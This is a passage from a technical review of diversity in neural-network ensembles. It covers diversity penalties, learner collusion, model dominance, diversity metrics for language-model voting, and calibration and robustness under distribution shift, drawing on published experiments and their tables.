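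For the Jensen-gap penalty, the harm takes a less direct route. As in negative correlation learning, a weight below 1 leaves the end point of training unchanged, so the penalty never pushes a confident member out of its corner. It weakens the force that brings a straggler in. Write $p_i$ for the probability that member $i$ gives to the true class and $\bar p$ for the average of all $M$ members. The training loss pushes $p_i$ upwards with a force of

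$$\frac1M\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{p_i}+\frac{\lambda}{\bar p}\right).$$

Without a penalty, the upward force on a member's probability for the true class is $1/(Mp_i)$, which becomes very large when the member is badly wrong. With a penalty weight of 0.9, most of the force depends instead on the average probability, which may already be high. If three members give the true class 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.20, the penalty cuts the upward force on the fourth to about a third of its ordinary strength. Training then does less to correct a mistake that the other members compensate for, and they are not guaranteed to compensate for it on new images.

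The penalties matter more because they often push members apart on images that the ensemble would otherwise get right. Abe and colleagues tested for this using a measure they call counterfactual accuracy. They measured how much the members of a penalised ensemble differed on each test image, then checked whether an ordinary ensemble had classified that image correctly. The ordinary ensemble was right on most of the images where the members differed most, and this share rose as the penalty grew, so the penalties were not separating only the members' errors.

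A good classifier is right about most images, so a penalty that doesn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones will mostly act on correct ones. To avoid this, the penalty would have to identify the images on which the ensemble is going to fail, which would already make it an error detector. The same test gave the same result for small networks and random forests. Small networks do better under the penalty because fewer of their predictions are both confident and correct, which leaves fewer for it to damage. In an ensemble of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, by contrast, about 55 per cent of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95 per cent of those were right.

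In the cow-and-camel example, a network that relies on the background is confident and correct on nearly every training photograph. An ensemble can satisfy a penalty on its training outputs by making one member less certain about cows on grass, without having to make that member use the animal's shape instead.

### Two predictions from the simplex argument

If the corner is the problem, models whose outputs have no corner should be able to differ safely. In regression, outputs have no upper limit, and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues tested this with large image classifiers trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy. The Jensen-gap penalty improved 12 of 16 ensembles, and stronger penalties brought larger gains. The tasks were still classification, on CIFAR-10 and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, so the result isolates the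 effect of the training loss quite well but is weak evidence about ordinary regression problems.

The argument also implies that diversity should harm less confident classifiers less. Label smoothing is a training method that sets the target for the true class a little below 1 to keep networks from becoming overconfident. With a smoothing of 0.1, Abe and colleagues found that accuracy still fell as diversity rose, and they report no significant change from the unsmoothed ensembles. These results are weaker than their description of smoothed models as less susceptible to the harm. Stronger smoothing might produce a significant change.

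This matters because capacity, accuracy and confidence tend to rise together, and the main experiment cannot separate them. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a model's size or its performance better predicts when a penalty will hurt. The squared-error result supports the simplex argument, but the label-smoothing result leaves some doubt about how much of the harm that argument explains.

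### A language model rewarded for differing

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tests a diversity reward on models that predict text one byte at a time. Such models are often unsure what comes next, so they should have more room to differ from one another than image classifiers do. The paper calls the Jensen gap the spread. Its ensembles mostly average their members' log probabilities, which gives the geometric spread, but it also reports results for averaged probabilities.

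Their first model had 2.76 million parameters. After training it on 125 bytes of text per parameter, they copied it, making the original the parent and the copy the branch. Both continued to 200 bytes per parameter on the same remaining text, but in different orders. The parent trained as usual, while the branch minimised its own loss minus $2\lambda$ times the spread between its predictions and the parent's. With $\lambda$ at 1, this amounts to training the branch to minimise the loss of the pair's geometric average.

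The two models shared most of their training, so they were much alike and had plenty of room to become more diverse. Without a reward for diversity, their spread was about a quarter of that between two models trained separately from the start. The losses below are measured on held-out text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Pair | Mean member loss | Spread | Loss, log probabilities averaged | Loss, probabilities averaged |
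|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, λ = 0 | 1542.1 | 7.5 | 1534.6 | 1534.8 |
| Branch, λ = 0.25 | 1543.2 | 8.9 | 1534.2 | 1534.5 |
| Branch, λ = 0.5 | 1544.7 | 11.0 | 1533.7 | 1534.1 |
| Branch, λ = 1 | 1554.4 | 20.4 | 1534.0 | 1536.0 |
| Independent seeds | 1542.1 | 30.3 | 1511.8 | 1514.2 |

As the weight increases from 0 to 0.5, the spread rises by 3.5 and the members' mean loss by 2.6, so the pair improves by about 0.9. The members' higher loss cancels 73 per cent of the added spread. From 0.5 to 1, the spread rises by another 9.4, but the members' mean loss rises by 9.7, so the pair gets slightly worse. Someone choosing the weight by spread alone would have picked 1, where the spread is nearly three times as large as without a reward.

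Two models trained from independent seeds beat every one of these settings. They reduce the pair's loss by 22.8 compared with the ordinary branch, about 24 times the best gain from the reward, and they are individually no worse. Training them takes more compute because neither can reuse the other's training. But the comparison shows that although the reward produced some of the spread, it did not recover the diversity lost through shared training or most of the reduction in loss.

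Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then repeated the experiment at four model sizes, from 2.76 to 50.7 million parameters, with the weight fixed at 1. The reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7.

| Parameters (millions) | Added spread | Added member loss | Share of spread cancelled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.76 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 94% | 0.7 |
| 6.46 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 93% | 0.8 |
| 21.4 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 106% | −0.6 |
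| 50.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 95% | 0.4 |

The net gains applied when the pair averaged log probabilities. When it averaged the probabilities themselves, as most deep ensembles do, the reward made it worse at every size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the loss of member accuracy "makes the penalty pointless".

That verdict is a little stronger than the experiment supports. Each size had only one parent and one branch, and repeating the parent's ordinary training changed its loss by up to 0.26, so the net gains in the table are not far above the noise. The larger models also never trained with a weight of 0.5, which had worked best for the smallest model. A milder reward might bring them a small gain too, but nothing in the results suggests a large one.

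Pushing a member away from the others helps the ensemble only as far as it offsets a mistake that the others make. Squared error gives the simplest illustration. Suppose the truth is 10 and both members predict 10. If training moves one prediction to 9 and the other to 11, the members' mean error rises from 0 to 1, the ambiguity rises from 0 to 1, and the ensemble's error stays at 0. The higher mean error cancels all the new disagreement because the ensemble had no error to correct. Even in models that are often unsure, worse members cancel about 95 per cent of the added spread, probably because most of the changes don't offset a mistake.

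*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses negative correlation learning with language models, and trains them one after another to avoid the problems of joint training. It applies the diversity term only to the top-ranked output, on the hypothesis that a distribution over so many possible outputs allows "pathological solutions for diversity".

### Larger models disagree less without any penalty

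Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much language models differ when nobody pushes them apart. They compared models that differed in their random seeds, and pairs from successive versions of the Qwen family. In each family, the spread followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{spread}\approx c\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $c$ is the spread at one billion parameters and $\gamma$ sets how fast it shrinks. They multiplied the spread of an ensemble with $S$ members by $S/(S-1)$ to compare ensembles of different sizes. The exponent $\gamma$ was 0.138 for the Pythia models, 0.118 for Qwen, about 0.16 and 0.15 for two DataDecide families, and 0.200 for Delphi. It was 0.082 for their own byte models on the same text.

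These exponents are small. Pythia's implies that spread falls by 27 per cent for each tenfold increase in model size, and Delphi's implies a fall of 37 per cent. Pythia's measured spread fell from 0.047 nats per byte at 14 million parameters to 0.030 at 405 million.

As models grow, they become more accurate, and members that are right about more things tend to disagree less. A designer who sees disagreement shrink therefore shouldn't necessarily force it back up. Abe and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers. As they widened a ResNet, its ensembles kept improving, while diversity rose at first and then fell. When they compared ensembles from a pool of varied architectures, the best ones also had strong members that differed little.

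Although the spread shrinks as models grow, ordinary seed ensembles seem to stay useful relative to the loss that remains. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the spread with the reducible loss, which is the part of a model's loss above the minimum that even a perfect predictor would incur. Averaging removed about 8 per cent of the reducible loss in the smallest Pythia models and about 12 per cent in the 405-million-parameter ones, because the rest of that loss fell faster than the spread did. These shares depend on an uncertain estimate of the minimum.

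Unfamiliar data also raise the spread without a penalty. On chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal mathematical proofs, the spread could be several times as large as on ordinary web text, and it still approximately followed a power law in model size.

### Where a penalty has helped

*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) makes the best case for a penalty on outputs. Its penalty, Sample Diversity, applies to images of random noise generated at each training step, not to the training images. It pushes the members' vectors of raw scores on the noise towards right angles to each other. Noise has no correct label, so the members can disagree about it without giving up a right answer.

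They trained ensembles of five ResNet-20s, which are much smaller than ResNet-18s despite the higher number, and tested them on ordinary and heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Some ensembles used independent networks, and others used one of two designs that need fewer parameters because members share weights. A TreeNet has common lower layers that split into separate branches. In a BatchEnsemble, all members use one set of weights, and each rescales it with a few numbers of its own.

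| Ensemble | Ordinary images, no penalty | Ordinary images, penalty | Corrupted images, no penalty | Corrupted images, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 93.6% | 93.3% | 54.3% | 57.9% |
| TreeNet | 91.9% | 91.6% | 52.3% | 54.5% |
| BatchEnsemble | 90.5% | 90.4% | 51.2% | 54.5% |

The penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2 to 4 percentage points in every design, while lowering it on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. On the corrupted images, a two-member TreeNet or BatchEnsemble with the penalty beat a five-member one without it. Independent networks gained the most accuracy, although Mehrtens and colleagues stress the benefit for members that share weights.

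The case for shared weights rests on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On ordinary images, the penalty cut BatchEnsemble's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.037 but barely changed the error for independent networks. Members that share weights start out more alike, so they may benefit more from being pushed apart. However, Mehrtens and colleagues adjusted each ensemble's confidence using labels from the test images, separately for each level of corruption. An engineer facing an unexpected shift would not have those labels, so the calibration figures are optimistic.

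Sharing alone does not make a penalty worthwhile, since the language-model branch also shared a great deal with its parent and gained very little. Where the penalty acts seems to matter more. Mehrtens and colleagues also tried two penalties that separate the members' full predictions on training images, and both lowered the independent networks' accuracy on corrupted images by half a point or less. One of them, negative correlation learning, became unstable at any weight above 0.00001. A third penalty, ADP, separates the members only on the wrong classes, so they can stay confident in the right one. It did better, chiefly by improving calibration on corrupted images. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute the first two penalties' weaker results to enforcing diversity on the correct class, which fits the simplex argument.

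It is less certain that diversity caused the gain from noise images. Training on noise might make each member more robust even if the members don't differ. A fair test would train the members on the same noise images with a goal other than disagreement, but the published comparison has no such control. When Mehrtens and colleagues replaced the noise with photographs from TinyImageNet, a TreeNet's accuracy on corrupted images dropped from 54.5 to 52.0 per cent, about the same as with no penalty, so the type of image clearly matters. Applying the penalty for only the first three epochs of training did not help either.

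*LoMETab* (2026) gives some indirect support for diversity in models of tabular data. It varies the rank of the changes that distinguish members and the scale of their random starting values. A higher rank made little difference to diversity when the starting scale was small but increased it at larger scales, and classification accuracy was broadly higher in the more diverse settings. However, the method has no diversity penalty, and a higher rank also gives the members more capacity, so diversity may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy.

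Few earlier methods clearly improved on plain deep ensembles of large networks, and Abe and colleagues found that most of those that did used additional data to create diversity. They tested only penalties on outputs and left penalties on gradients, features and weights for later work. Mehrtens and colleagues pushed the members' weight vectors apart. This did not improve independent networks or TreeNets, but it helped BatchEnsemble under corruption, perhaps because its members have few ways to change their weights without changing their predictions.

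The simplex argument does not rule out penalties on gradients or features. Two networks can both assign a probability near 1 to "cow" for the same photograph while one relies on the grass and the other on the animal. Their outputs are near the same corner of the simplex even though their gradients point in different directions.

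## Is the diversity that a penalty produces real?

Suppose two networks make identical predictions, and we add 3 to every output of one and subtract 3 from every output of the other. Their average stays the same and neither network has learned anything new, but their ambiguity rises from 0 to 9. Training can produce the same effect. If two regressors predict $y+c$ and $y-c$, the mean member error and the ambiguity both equal $c^2$, so the ensemble's error is 0 for any value of $c$. Jeffares and colleagues use the metaphor "learner collusion" for such shifts, which gradient descent produces because the training loss does not penalize them. Independent training pulls $c$ back to zero, but in joint training, where the penalty weight is 1, the loss depends only on the average, so shifts that cancel do not change it.

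Weights just below 1 do discourage the shifts, but only weakly. For squared error, Jeffares and colleagues show that training with a penalty weight $\lambda$ is equivalent to training each member independently towards a displaced target,

$$\tilde y=y-\alpha(\bar f-y),\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

If the truth is 10 and the ensemble's average is 11, each member's target is 9 at a weight of 0.75, about 7.8 at 0.9, and 1 at 0.99. Each member has to overshoot to correct the average, and the overshoot grows very quickly as the weight approaches 1.

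### Looking for offsetting shifts

Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion in ensembles of small networks on four tabular regression tasks. They raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment ten times. Ambiguity on test data stayed fairly low at most weights, then rose sharply near 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. This alone is weak evidence of collusion, because large independent errors that cancel would produce the same result.

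Their second test is more telling. For each member they computed its average deviation from the ensemble,

$$b_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f_j(x_i)-\bar f(x_i)\big),$$

and subtracted it from all of that member's predictions. These corrections sum to zero over the members, so the ensemble's predictions do not change. In joint training, the subtraction typically removed about half of the ambiguity. At least that half came from constant shifts, which have nothing to do with the inputs. The other half could still include collusion. If one network were 3 above the average on half of the inputs and 3 below it on the rest, its average deviation would be zero and the subtraction would remove nothing.

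They also dropped 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the members at random. This raised the error sharply at weights near 1 but had little effect at lower weights. In the two-regressor example with $c=3$, losing either member raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

Constant shifts cannot explain why jointly trained ensembles predict badly, because they cancel on new inputs just as they do on training inputs. The errors must come from shifts that vary with the input. Training may have made two members' shifts of $+3$ and $-3$ cancel on a training example, but if the shifts are $+3$ and $-1$ on a new example, the members' average is off by 1. Jeffares and colleagues test for this only indirectly, by comparing the ensemble's loss on training and test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap between the two losses grows much larger under joint training than under independent training. Collusion would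 produce such a gap, but so would ordinary overfitting by an ensemble with more effective capacity, and the comparison cannot distinguish the two causes. On one tabular task, which used data from Facebook, ambiguity rose enormously but test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature held almost all of the predictive information there, so real diversity could not have helped much.

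There is a better case against one rival explanation, that joint training does badly because it gives every member the same gradient. Members get the same gradient when the ensemble averages raw scores but not when it averages probabilities, and joint training does badly in both cases.

The cost of joint training on standard tasks is large. These are accuracies on ImageNet for ensembles that average probabilities:

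| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ResNet-34s | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 5 ResNet-18s | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 DenseNets | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 5 MobileNet V3-smalls | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| 5 SqueezeNets | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Three other ensembles lost between 6.6 and 7.6 percentage points. Jeffares and colleagues tried six weights with ResNets on the CIFAR datasets, and a weight of 1 gave the worst accuracy. Collusion typically appeared only as the weight approached 1, so it probably doesn't explain the losses that Abe and colleagues found at moderate weights. The harm to confident, correct predictions is a more likely cause of those losses.

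### Between independent and joint training

Some ensembles do best at a weight between 0 and 1. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) trained ensembles with the same objective, averaging the members' raw scores. They began with networks far too small to do the task alone. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, 256 networks with four hidden units each had an error rate of 16.3 per cent when trained independently and 10.3 per cent when trained at a weight of 0.95. A single network with about as many parameters as all 256 together had an error rate of 10.2 per cent.

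With larger networks the advantage disappeared. Webb and colleagues trained three ensembles of DenseNets on CIFAR-100, each of which filled about the same amount of memory, and measured these error rates:

| Penalty weight | 16 small members | 8 medium members | 4 large members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

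Only the smallest networks gained from the penalty, and only at the middle weight. In a further experiment with 16 simple convolutional networks, the best penalty weight fell steadily as the members grew from 70,000 parameters to 1.2 million. This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that the penalty went from helping to hurting as they enlarged their networks.

At a weight of 1, the DenseNets also showed what Webb and colleagues call model dominance, in which one member becomes accurate and the rest stay poor. When an ensemble averages raw scores, one member that fits the data closely can bring the joint loss down alone, which leaves little training signal to move the others from their random starting values. In one ensemble of ten convolutional networks, only one developed strong filters in its first layer. The nine barely trained networks differ from the trained one, so a measure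 of disagreement could make this ensemble look diverse. Jeffares and colleagues regard dominance as a symptom of the same underlying problem as collusion. In dominance, though, the stalled members contribute almost nothing to the ensemble, whereas in collusion a shifted member contributes an error that another member has to cancel.

Webb and colleagues found that, in each trial, the member with the lowest error after three epochs also dominated at the end. An engineer could therefore detect a failing run and stop it after a few epochs.

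Tests with missing members suggest that the small networks' gain was real. At a weight of 1, the 256 tiny networks were accurate together but got worse quickly when some were removed. At 0.99 they were just as accurate, and remained so with more than half of them removed. Accuracy would be unlikely to hold up this way if the gain came from members' shifts offsetting one another. The independently trained ensemble also tolerated missing members, but it was less accurate to begin with, and adding more members did not help.

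### Orthogonal weights, identical functions

Diversity can also be an artefact of where in the network it is measured. Suppose two members receive the features $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first member's hidden layer passes them on as $(x_1,x_2)$, and the second's swaps them to $(x_2,x_1)$. Written out as lists, the hidden weights are $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, which have an inner product of zero. If the first member's output layer computes $2z_1+3z_2$ from its hidden values and the second's computes $3z_1+2z_2$, both members output $2x_1+3x_2$. Two copies of the same function would therefore fully satisfy an orthogonality penalty on the hidden weights.

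Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, found this in trained networks. A last-layer ensemble consists of many small classifiers, or heads, that share the features of one frozen network, so it needs much less computation than a deep ensemble. It is usually used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where strong disagreement among the heads flags an input as unfamiliar. The AUC below is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

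One experiment used 32 two-layer heads on a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, with the digits 5 to 9 as unfamiliar inputs. One penalty pushed the heads' first-layer weights towards orthogonality. Another pushed the covariance matrix of all the heads' hidden activations towards the identity matrix, so that activations in different heads became uncorrelated.

| Penalty | Diversity of activations | Variance of predictions (thousandths) | AUC, digits 5 to 9 |
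|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.124 | 0.888 |
| Orthogonal weights | 0.015 | 0.117 | 0.887 |
| Uncorrelated activations | 0.520 | 0.722 | 0.944 |

Accuracy on the familiar digits was 99.8 per cent in all three cases. Making the weights orthogonal had no measurable effect, because the output layer could undo it. The jump in activation diversity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second penalty acts directly on the activations. The variance of the predictions is better evidence. It rose about sixfold on average, but varied so much across the ten runs that its standard deviation exceeded its mean. Detection improved more consistently.

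Orthogonal weights helped when each head had only one layer, so no later layer could undo the change. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they raised the AUC from 0.812 to 0.843 for images from similar datasets and from 0.858 to 0.892 for very different ones, such as handwritten digits and textures. Two-layer heads with uncorrelated activations scored higher still, at 0.858 and 0.912. Without the penalty, the same two-layer heads scored 0.725 and 0.758, so the gain did not come from the extra layer.

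These scores are modest for 32 heads. The highest class probability from the single ResNet-18, with no ensemble, scored 0.859 and 0.909, and a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data beat both. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is not the best.

More diverse predictions did not guarantee better detection. On a weaker network with about 81 per cent accuracy, ten heads with uncorrelated activations had more than 150 times the prediction variance of heads with orthogonal weights, but their AUC was lower, at 0.591 compared with 0.644 on similar images and 0.605 compared with 0.679 on very different ones. Gillis and colleagues attribute this to the weaker network's poor features. Varying the heads cannot restore information that the shared network has discarded. On the ResNet-18, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 4 kept increasing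 diversity but made detection worse.

Detection is also an easier goal than robust prediction. If the heads disagree about the cow on the beach, a person can check the photograph, but the heads' average prediction may still be "camel".

### Orthogonal wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, designed adaptive diversity promoting, the ADP penalty that did comparatively well in Mehrtens and colleagues' tests. To leave the true class alone, they removed it from each member's list of probabilities, rescaled what was left to length 1, and put the resulting vectors side by side in a matrix $\tilde M$. Their measure of diversity is

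$$\det\!\big(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\big),$$

the squared volume that the vectors span. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the vectors are at right angles. The full penalty rewards the logarithm of this volume and also the entropy of the averaged prediction, which Pang and colleagues prove is necessary for the volume term to work properly.

With "horse" as a third class in the cow-and-camel example, one member might give a photograph of a cow probabilities of 0.98 for cow, 0.02 for camel and 0 for horse, while the other gives 0.98 for cow, 0 for camel and 0.02 for horse. After rescaling, the leftover vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so diversity is at its maximum of 1. But both members give the right answer with the same probability, so the Jensen gap for averaged probabilities is zero, and both could be relying on the grass in the photograph. The measure also requires more classes than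 members. With only "cow" and "camel" there is one wrong class, so the leftover vectors of two members can never be at right angles.

The penalty was meant to protect against adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, deliberate changes that fool a classifier. Pang and colleagues reasoned that if members favour different wrong answers, a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. They reported much better robustness on three image datasets with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Later evaluations with stronger attacks did not confirm the claimed robustness. Making the wrong answers orthogonal on training images evidently did not force an attacker to find a different change for each member.

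### Disagreement as a sign of weak members

Engineers also use diversity measures to choose which existing models to combine, and in that case a high score may only mean that some of the models are bad. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested five such measures on 30 language models, using 356 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Kim calculated the gain from voting for each of the 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models. This gain is the accuracy of the group's majority vote minus the accuracy of its best member.

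Voting beat the best member in only 9.98 per cent of the groups of three, although a perfect judge choosing among the members' answers would have beaten that member in every group. The figure rises to 18.71 per cent when the best member is picked on half of the questions and compared with the vote on the other half, which is fairer to the vote.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gain for groups of three. The correlations in the second and third columns control for accuracy.

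| Measure, averaged over pairs unless noted | No control | Best member's accuracy held constant | Best and mean accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two is wrong | −0.650 | −0.799 | +0.339 |
| Exactly one is wrong (disagreement) | −0.667 | −0.742 | +0.292 |
| Shared errors as a share of all errors | +0.537 | +0.530 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity (whole group) | −0.537 | −0.532 | +0.049 |
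| Both are wrong (co-failure) | −0.449 | −0.815 | −0.432 |

Focal diversity measures how rarely the other members fail on the questions that one member gets wrong. Without controls, disagreement seems to hurt ensemble accuracy and overlapping errors seem to help it, probably because weak models disagree with strong ones. Two weak models and a strong one disagree often, and the weak pair can outvote the strong one. When the best and mean member accuracy are held constant, the associations of four measures with ensemble accuracy change sign, though that of focal diversity ends up close to zero.

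The flipped signs aren't solid evidence that disagreement helps. The first measure has a rank correlation of 0.991 with the members' mean error rate, so holding accuracy constant leaves almost no variation in the measure to study. Its coefficient shrank from +0.339 to +0.092 when Kim controlled for accuracy more flexibly.

For two models with a given mean accuracy, the disagreement rate determines the co-failure rate, so reporting both as separate support for an ensemble counts the same evidence twice. Suppose both models are right on 70 questions out of 100, both are wrong on 10, and they split on 20. Their mean error rate is 20 per cent, which equals the co-failure rate plus half the disagreement rate. At the same mean accuracy, four more split questions mean two fewer shared failures.

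Co-failure was the only measure whose correlation with the gain kept the same sign throughout. That correlation ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 in Kim's main robustness checks and was close to zero in a pool of nine Chinese models. Co-failure only weakly predicted which groups of three would beat their best member. When Kim measured it on half of the questions and used it to predict results on the other half, the AUC was 0.597, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

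The audit covered only the 356 questions on which all 30 models gave a readable answer, and these were easier than the 144 that Kim left out. The groups also share members, so they amount to far fewer than 31,900 independent observations, and Kim therefore reports no significance tests on them. The audit did not involve a diversity penalty, but a penalty that makes members worse will also make them disagree more, so a study that reports only the rise in disagreement does not show whether the penalty did anything else.

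### Checks for real diversity

The main test of whether diversity was worthwhile is the loss of the averaged prediction on held-out data. The following checks help explain why that loss is higher than expected, or show when a high diversity score means little.

- Measure differences in the members' predictions rather than in their weights, on inputs that played no part in training.
- Subtract each member's average deviation from the ensemble and measure the ambiguity again. This needs no labels. It works for regressors and for classifiers that average raw scores, but it catches only constant shifts.
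- Drop members at random, and compare the damage with that in an ordinary ensemble of the same size. A sharp loss can mean collusion, but specialists that each handle different inputs would also be missed. To tell them apart, test the members individually. A specialist is accurate on some recognisable group of inputs, and a member with a large constant shift is off everywhere.
- Report the mean member loss next to the Jensen gap, for both the penalised ensemble and one trained from independent seeds. Offsetting shifts raise the two by the same amount, so the gap alone will make a colluding ensemble look better than it is.
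- When choosing among existing models, compare groups whose members are about equally accurate. Pick the group and its best single member on one set of questions, then compare them on another.

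## Does diversity that comes without a penalty help under distribution shift?

Different seeds, architectures and training data can make ensemble members differ without a penalty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether the resulting ensembles perform well on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, each at five intensities, and compared deep ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods of estimating uncertainty. Every method lost accuracy as the distortion grew, but the ensembles remained the most accurate.

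They also measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s)-\text{confidence}(B_s)\big| .$$

If a network is 90 per cent confident about a group of images and right about 60 per cent of them, the gap between its confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.30. The methods had similarly low errors on lightly distorted images, and the ensembles had the lowest errors on heavily distorted ones. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's raw scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy on validation data, worked well on ordinary images but much less well as the distortion increased.

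Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit, though accuracy and calibration kept improving a little up to 50 members. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, an approximate Bayesian network gave much better probabilities than ensembles under strong shifts, even though it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits.

### Why averaging improves calibration

A prediction's confidence is the probability of its most likely class. The confidence of an averaged prediction cannot exceed the members' average confidence, and it is lower whenever they favour different classes. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy. Networks are usually overconfident on shifted data, so both changes narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the members are already well calibrated, they can leave the ensemble underconfident.

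This may explain why some earlier studies found deep ensembles no better calibrated than their members. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using 420 models and eight tasks. The shifts were realistic, including wildlife cameras in new places, tissue slides with different stains and X-rays from different scanners. Ensembling improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted data, whichever calibration method they combined it with. Ensembles of classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) gave the best results.

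Calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average afterwards. This is probably because calibrating the average on in-distribution data removes its underconfidence, and that underconfidence is useful once accuracy drops. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-distribution, which fits this explanation.

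A well-calibrated ensemble can still give the wrong answer. Wrongly labeling the beach cow "camel" with a probability of 0.55 is only less misleading than doing so with 0.95.

### Robustness or ordinary accuracy?

Ensembles are also more accurate than their members on ordinary data, and more accurate models generally do better on shifted data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether ensembles are more robust than their accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

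They tested for effective robustness, which means having a lower error on shifted data than the error on ordinary data predicts. The prediction comes from plotting many single models' errors on ordinary data against their errors on a shifted dataset, because the points often lie close to a line. Suppose that single models with 10 per cent error on ordinary images have 25 per cent on shifted ones, and models with 8 per cent have 21 per cent. An ensemble that reduces the ordinary error from 10 to 8 per cent is effectively robust only if its shifted error is below about 21 per cent.

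Abe and colleagues fitted the line to 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, then added ensembles of four networks. The shifted datasets included CIFAR10.1, ImageNetV2 (a new test set collected the same way as ImageNet's) and CINIC10 (CIFAR-10's classes with pictures from ImageNet). The ensembles fell on the same line as the single models, and lines fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1 per cent. The same pattern held for cross-entropy, for the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) and for ensembles of mixed architectures.

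If ensembles follow the single-model line, a better single model should match an ensemble's performance. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR10.1.

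Disagreement itself proved a poor alarm for unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble it splits exactly:

$$U(\bar f)=\text{variance among members}+\text{average of the members' own } U .$$

If one member gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, with an average of 0.30. Their average prediction of 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.48, and the difference of 0.18 is their disagreement. Across whole datasets, members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared shifted and ordinary images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same, so the members' own uncertainty accounted for the rise.

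Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and saw no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion, which seemed to rule out a larger network as a substitute for an ensemble. This is compatible with the result from Abe and colleagues, because they compared models that were equally accurate on ordinary images, and doubling the filters need not make a network as accurate as an ensemble on those images. Abe and colleagues accept that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that ensembling remains a reliable way to improve a given network. They claim that an ensemble's gain under shift is what its higher accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

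The test also assumes a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This relationship holds for resampled photographs, but it is not guaranteed to hold when a spurious correlation reverses. For example, two networks can be equally accurate on cows in pastures while only one of them recognises a cow on a beach.

### Mixed architectures and training methods

Members with the same architecture may have the same blind spots, which is a reason to mix architectures. A year later, Abe and colleagues studied the benefits and drawbacks of mixing. They used 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet, grouped the trained networks by performance, and randomly picked sets of four from within each group. For CIFAR-10, they compared 1,050 mixed ensembles with 22 single-architecture ensembles, and for ImageNet, 427 with 3. They tested the ensembles on ordinary data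 and on shifted data (CINIC10 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-C for ImageNet).

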